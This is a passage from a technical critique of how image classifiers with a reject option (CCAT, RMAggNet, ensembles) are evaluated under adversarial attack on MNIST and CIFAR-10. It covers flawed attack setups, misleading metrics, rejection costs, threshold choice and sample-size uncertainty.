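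The error rates on clean data support this inference. With a threshold of 0.30, CCAT accepted and mislabelled 8.1% of unchanged EMNIST images. An attacker could have kept these errors by leaving the images alone, but PGD changed them until CCAT rejected them, which lowered the error rate. An attack that searched for confident errors, and kept the unchanged image when it found nothing better, could not have lowered the error rate in this way. The error measure of Stutz and colleagues avoids the problem by counting an error on either the clean or the attacked version of an image.

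In their own tests, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 68.4% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.03. The comparison is rough because their network, threshold and error measure were different, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a drop to 1.0% at a larger budget. These tables therefore give little support to the recommendation to use CCAT against strong attackers.

The MNIST table gives no rates for the Boundary Attack on CCAT, only a note that the attack failed to find initial adversaries, the mislabelled images it needs as starting points. Because the attack never started, the missing result should not count as 0% incorrect. A starting image was easy to find, since CCAT accepted 99.4% of clean digits with the right label at a threshold of 0.40. To attack an image of a 7, the tester could have started from almost any image of a 3.

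The Boundary Attack ran on RMAggNet, but it probably counted a rejection as a success and then searched for the nearest rejected image. At an L2 budget of 3 and without correction, it left 0.7% of images correct, 99.3% rejected and none incorrect. Fentham and colleagues attribute the absence of errors to the reject option. At the same budget, PGD left 46.5% correct, 34.1% rejected and 19.4% incorrect.

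If the two attacks used the same images, RMAggNet labels at most 0.7% of them correctly under both attacks, and accepts but mislabels at least 19.4% under one or both. A tester should record the worst outcome for each image, counting an error as worse than a rejection and a rejection as worse than a correct label. This requires separate attacks to cause errors and rejections, because the easiest way to prevent a correct label is often to get the image rejected.

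### Comparing settings that reject equally often

A fair comparison also needs settings that reject about the same share of clean images. On clean CIFAR-10, Fentham and colleagues report 42.46% correct, 59.96% rejected and 0.58% incorrect for RMAggNet without correction, which adds to 103.00%. The same row appears in the conference version of the paper, while all the other rows in the tables add to 100%, apart from rounding. Changing one digit, to 56.96% rejected, would bring the total to 100%. Whichever figure is wrong, the system rejects 57% to 60% of clean images.

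The closest match is the unanimous ensemble, which rejects 59.83%. The cells again give correct, rejected and incorrect percentages.

| CIFAR-10 test | RMAggNet, no correction | Ensemble, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, as published | 42.5 / 60.0 / 0.6 | 39.2 / 59.8 / 1.0 |
| Open-box, L2 0.30 | 28.7 / 69.1 / 2.2 | 23.1 / 70.2 / 6.7 |
| Open-box, L∞ 0.05 | 9.5 / 65.2 / 25.3 | 0.2 / 14.8 / 85.0 |
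| Transfer, L2 0.30 | 34.7 / 64.5 / 0.8 | 30.5 / 67.8 / 1.7 |
| Transfer, L∞ 0.05 | 16.2 / 75.6 / 8.2 | 16.8 / 77.9 / 5.3 |
| Transfer, L∞ 0.10 | 4.4 / 70.1 / 25.5 | 10.0 / 75.6 / 14.4 |

RMAggNet makes far fewer errors than the ensemble under open-box attack. But each defence faced an attack made with its own stand-in, and the one for RMAggNet is known to have failed at a larger budget. On the transfer images, which were the same for both defences, RMAggNet does slightly better in L2 and worse in L∞. On MNIST, the surrogate had the same design as one of the ensemble's own networks. If that was also true on CIFAR-10, the transfer attack should have been stronger against the ensemble than against RMAggNet. A weaker attack may therefore explain much of RMAggNet's large open-box advantage on CIFAR-10.

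The evidence for RMAggNet is stronger on MNIST. Without correction, RMAggNet rejected 3.2% of clean digits, and the unanimous ensemble rejected 2.6%. On the same transfer images at an L∞ budget of 0.10, RMAggNet classified 80.5% correctly and 1.0% incorrectly, compared with 62.8% and 5.1% for the ensemble.

The ranking reverses for images that are not digits. Fentham and colleagues gave these MNIST systems pictures of clothing, which the systems should always reject. At the same two settings, RMAggNet labelled 3.9% of the pictures as digits and the ensemble labelled none. The researchers suggest that RMAggNet's networks, which only have to separate two groups of digits, may rely on simple features that clothes share with digits.

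CCAT's rejection rate is harder to match. On clean CIFAR-10 it rejects 52.5% at a threshold of 0.90 and 98.9% at 1.0, and no thresholds in between are reported. The clean tables include eleven thresholds each for CCAT and the ensemble, but the attack tables include only four each, so several close matches on clean data can't be compared under attack. For example, RMAggNet with one correction rejects 40.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the ensemble rejects 40.2% at a threshold of 0.90, but the ensemble's attack results at that threshold are missing.

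### Accuracy on accepted inputs

Some evaluations report accuracy only on the inputs that a classifier accepts. At an L∞ budget of 0.05 on MNIST, RMAggNet without correction was right on 79.0% of images, rejected 20.4% and was wrong on 0.6%. It accepted 79.6%, so its accuracy on accepted inputs was 79.0/79.6, or 99.2%. With three corrections, it was right on 95.7% of images and accepted 98.5%, so its accuracy on accepted inputs was 97.2%.

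The version without correction has higher accuracy on accepted inputs, although it labelled 167 fewer images per thousand correctly. An attack that causes rejections barely affects this measure. If an attacker got 900 of 1,000 images rejected and the classifier labelled the other 100 correctly, accuracy on accepted inputs would be 100%. If a defence rejects everything, the measure is undefined because there are no accepted inputs to divide by.

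Subtracting the incorrect rate from 100% is no better, since CCAT would score 100% on attacked MNIST images without labelling any of them.

Accuracy on accepted inputs is useful for judging how far to trust a label the classifier gives, but a reader also needs the acceptance rate to know how often it gives one.

### What a rejection costs

Rejected inputs still need handling, and if they go to a person, an attacker can overwhelm that person without producing a single wrong label. CCAT is easy to attack in this way, even without access to its parameters. On MNIST, at an L2 budget of 0.5, CCAT's top label was correct for 98.2% of the transfer images, but with a threshold of 0.30 it rejected 90.2% of those images.

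The usual way to account for this is to assign a penalty to each rejection. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard version for classifiers, in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, a fixed amount c between 0 and 0.5 for a rejection, and 0 for a correct label. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, the policy with the lowest average penalty is Chow's rule, which rejects an input when its highest score is below 1 − c. At c = 0.1, for example, the classifier should reject any input whose highest score is below 0.9. An attacker can make the scores inaccurate, so under attack this threshold may no longer give the lowest average penalty.

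The same prices can be applied to measured rates. For 100 inputs, the cost is the number of wrong labels plus c times the number of rejections. These are the costs for MNIST under open-box L∞ attack at 0.05, with the lowest in each column in bold:

| Defence | c = 0.005 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, threshold 0.30 | **0.5** | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
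| RMAggNet, no correction | 0.7 | **1.6** | 2.6 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| RMAggNet, 1 correction | 1.3 | 1.7 | **2.1** | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| RMAggNet, 2 corrections | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | **2.8** | 3.6 |
| RMAggNet, 3 corrections | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | **3.4** |

Each setting is the best choice for some weighting of rejections against wrong labels. Even if CCAT's 0% incorrect rate is accurate, CCAT beats RMAggNet here only when a wrong label is more than about 130 times as bad as a rejection. That might be true of a system that releases drugs to patients, but probably not of one that sorts post. At a budget of 0.30, RMAggNet classifies almost nothing correctly, and CCAT would be the better choice whenever a rejection is up to half as bad as a wrong label, again if its 0% is accurate.

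A fixed penalty treats all rejections alike, unlike the one Chen and colleagues propose. In their total robust loss, the attacker can impose either the penalty for an error or the penalty for a rejection on each image. In one version, rejecting a slightly changed image carries a penalty but rejecting a heavily changed one does not. For a classifier without a reject option, the loss equals the ordinary error under attack. Under this measure, rejecting every MNIST digit after a barely visible change would count heavily against CCAT.

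The cost on clean data matters too, because most inputs to most systems are not attacks. At c = 0.1, RMAggNet without correction has a cost of more than 6 per 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, nearly all of it from rejections.

### Choosing a setting before the attack

A deployed classifier has to use one setting for all inputs, since it can't identify which ones are attacks. Fentham and colleagues aim for the most correct answers on clean data and the fewest incorrect ones under attack, but these aims favour opposite settings. On clean CIFAR-10, RMAggNet does best with three corrections, at 77.1% correct. Its lowest incorrect rate under an L2 attack at 0.30 is 2.2%, which it reaches only without correction, and at that setting it rejects more than half of clean photographs.

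They write that at this budget RMAggNet has "a lower incorrectness and higher correctness than both methods". The version of RMAggNet with the highest correct rate, 64.0%, has an incorrect rate of 20.7%, while the version with the lowest incorrect rate, 2.2%, has a correct rate of 28.7%. The 64.0% and 2.2% rates are better than the best ones listed for the other two defences, but no single version of RMAggNet achieves both.

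A tester can prevent this confusion by fixing the setting on held-out clean images before running any attack, as Stutz and colleagues did. The results for all other settings are still worth publishing, because users differ in how willing they are to accept rejections. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the error-reject curve as a common way to show this trade-off, plotting the error rate against the share of inputs rejected as the threshold varies. Under attack, the tester could plot the correct and incorrect rates against the clean rejection rate, so that readers can compare defences that reject ordinary users' inputs equally often. An attack designed for one threshold may be weak at another, so the tester should repeat the attack for each setting.

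Recent benchmarks also summarise the whole curve in one number. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that are accepted and mislabelled over every possible acceptance rate, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the training methods with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack did not reliably have the best AUGRC on the same attacked images. Two of the most accurate baselines ranked comparatively poorly because their confidence was less useful for identifying wrong labels. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone could therefore lead someone to choose a poor network for a system that rejects inputs. A drawback of AUGRC is that its average includes thresholds nobody would use.

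### How much the sample can show

Fentham and colleagues do not state how many images they attacked. All the rates under attack are multiples of 0.1%, which would fit a sample of 1,000, though this is also an inference.

If they did use 1,000 images, an incorrect rate of 0% means no errors in 1,000 trials. A defence with a true error rate of 0.3% would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates up to about 0.3%. With 100 images, the limit would be about 3%. For other rates, the 95% intervals are:

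| Errors in 1,000 images | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| 22 | 2.2% | 1.5% to 3.3% |
| 26 | 2.6% | 1.8% to 3.8% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

The middle rows show the errors of RMAggNet without correction and CCAT with a threshold of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.30. The difference of four images is too small to show that RMAggNet makes fewer errors. The gap in correct answers, 28.7% against none, is much too large to be due to chance, and so is the 35-point gap between the transfer and open-box attacks on the MNIST ensemble.

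When two defences are tested on the same images, a tester can compare them more sharply by counting the images on which only one fails. If RMAggNet and CCAT had made 20 of their errors on the same images, the comparison would rest on the remaining 2 errors for RMAggNet and 6 for CCAT. The tester needs the outcome for each image to do this, and the three rates don't include it.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images, not differences between training runs or randomness in the defence. On clean CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 79.34%, 79.54% and 79.35% at three thresholds so low that it rejected nothing. A deterministic ensemble would have scored the same each time, so this one probably had some randomness at test time. The source may be dropout, which switches off random units and is normally active only in training. If its outputs were random, an open-box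 attack should have averaged gradients over several runs of the ensemble.
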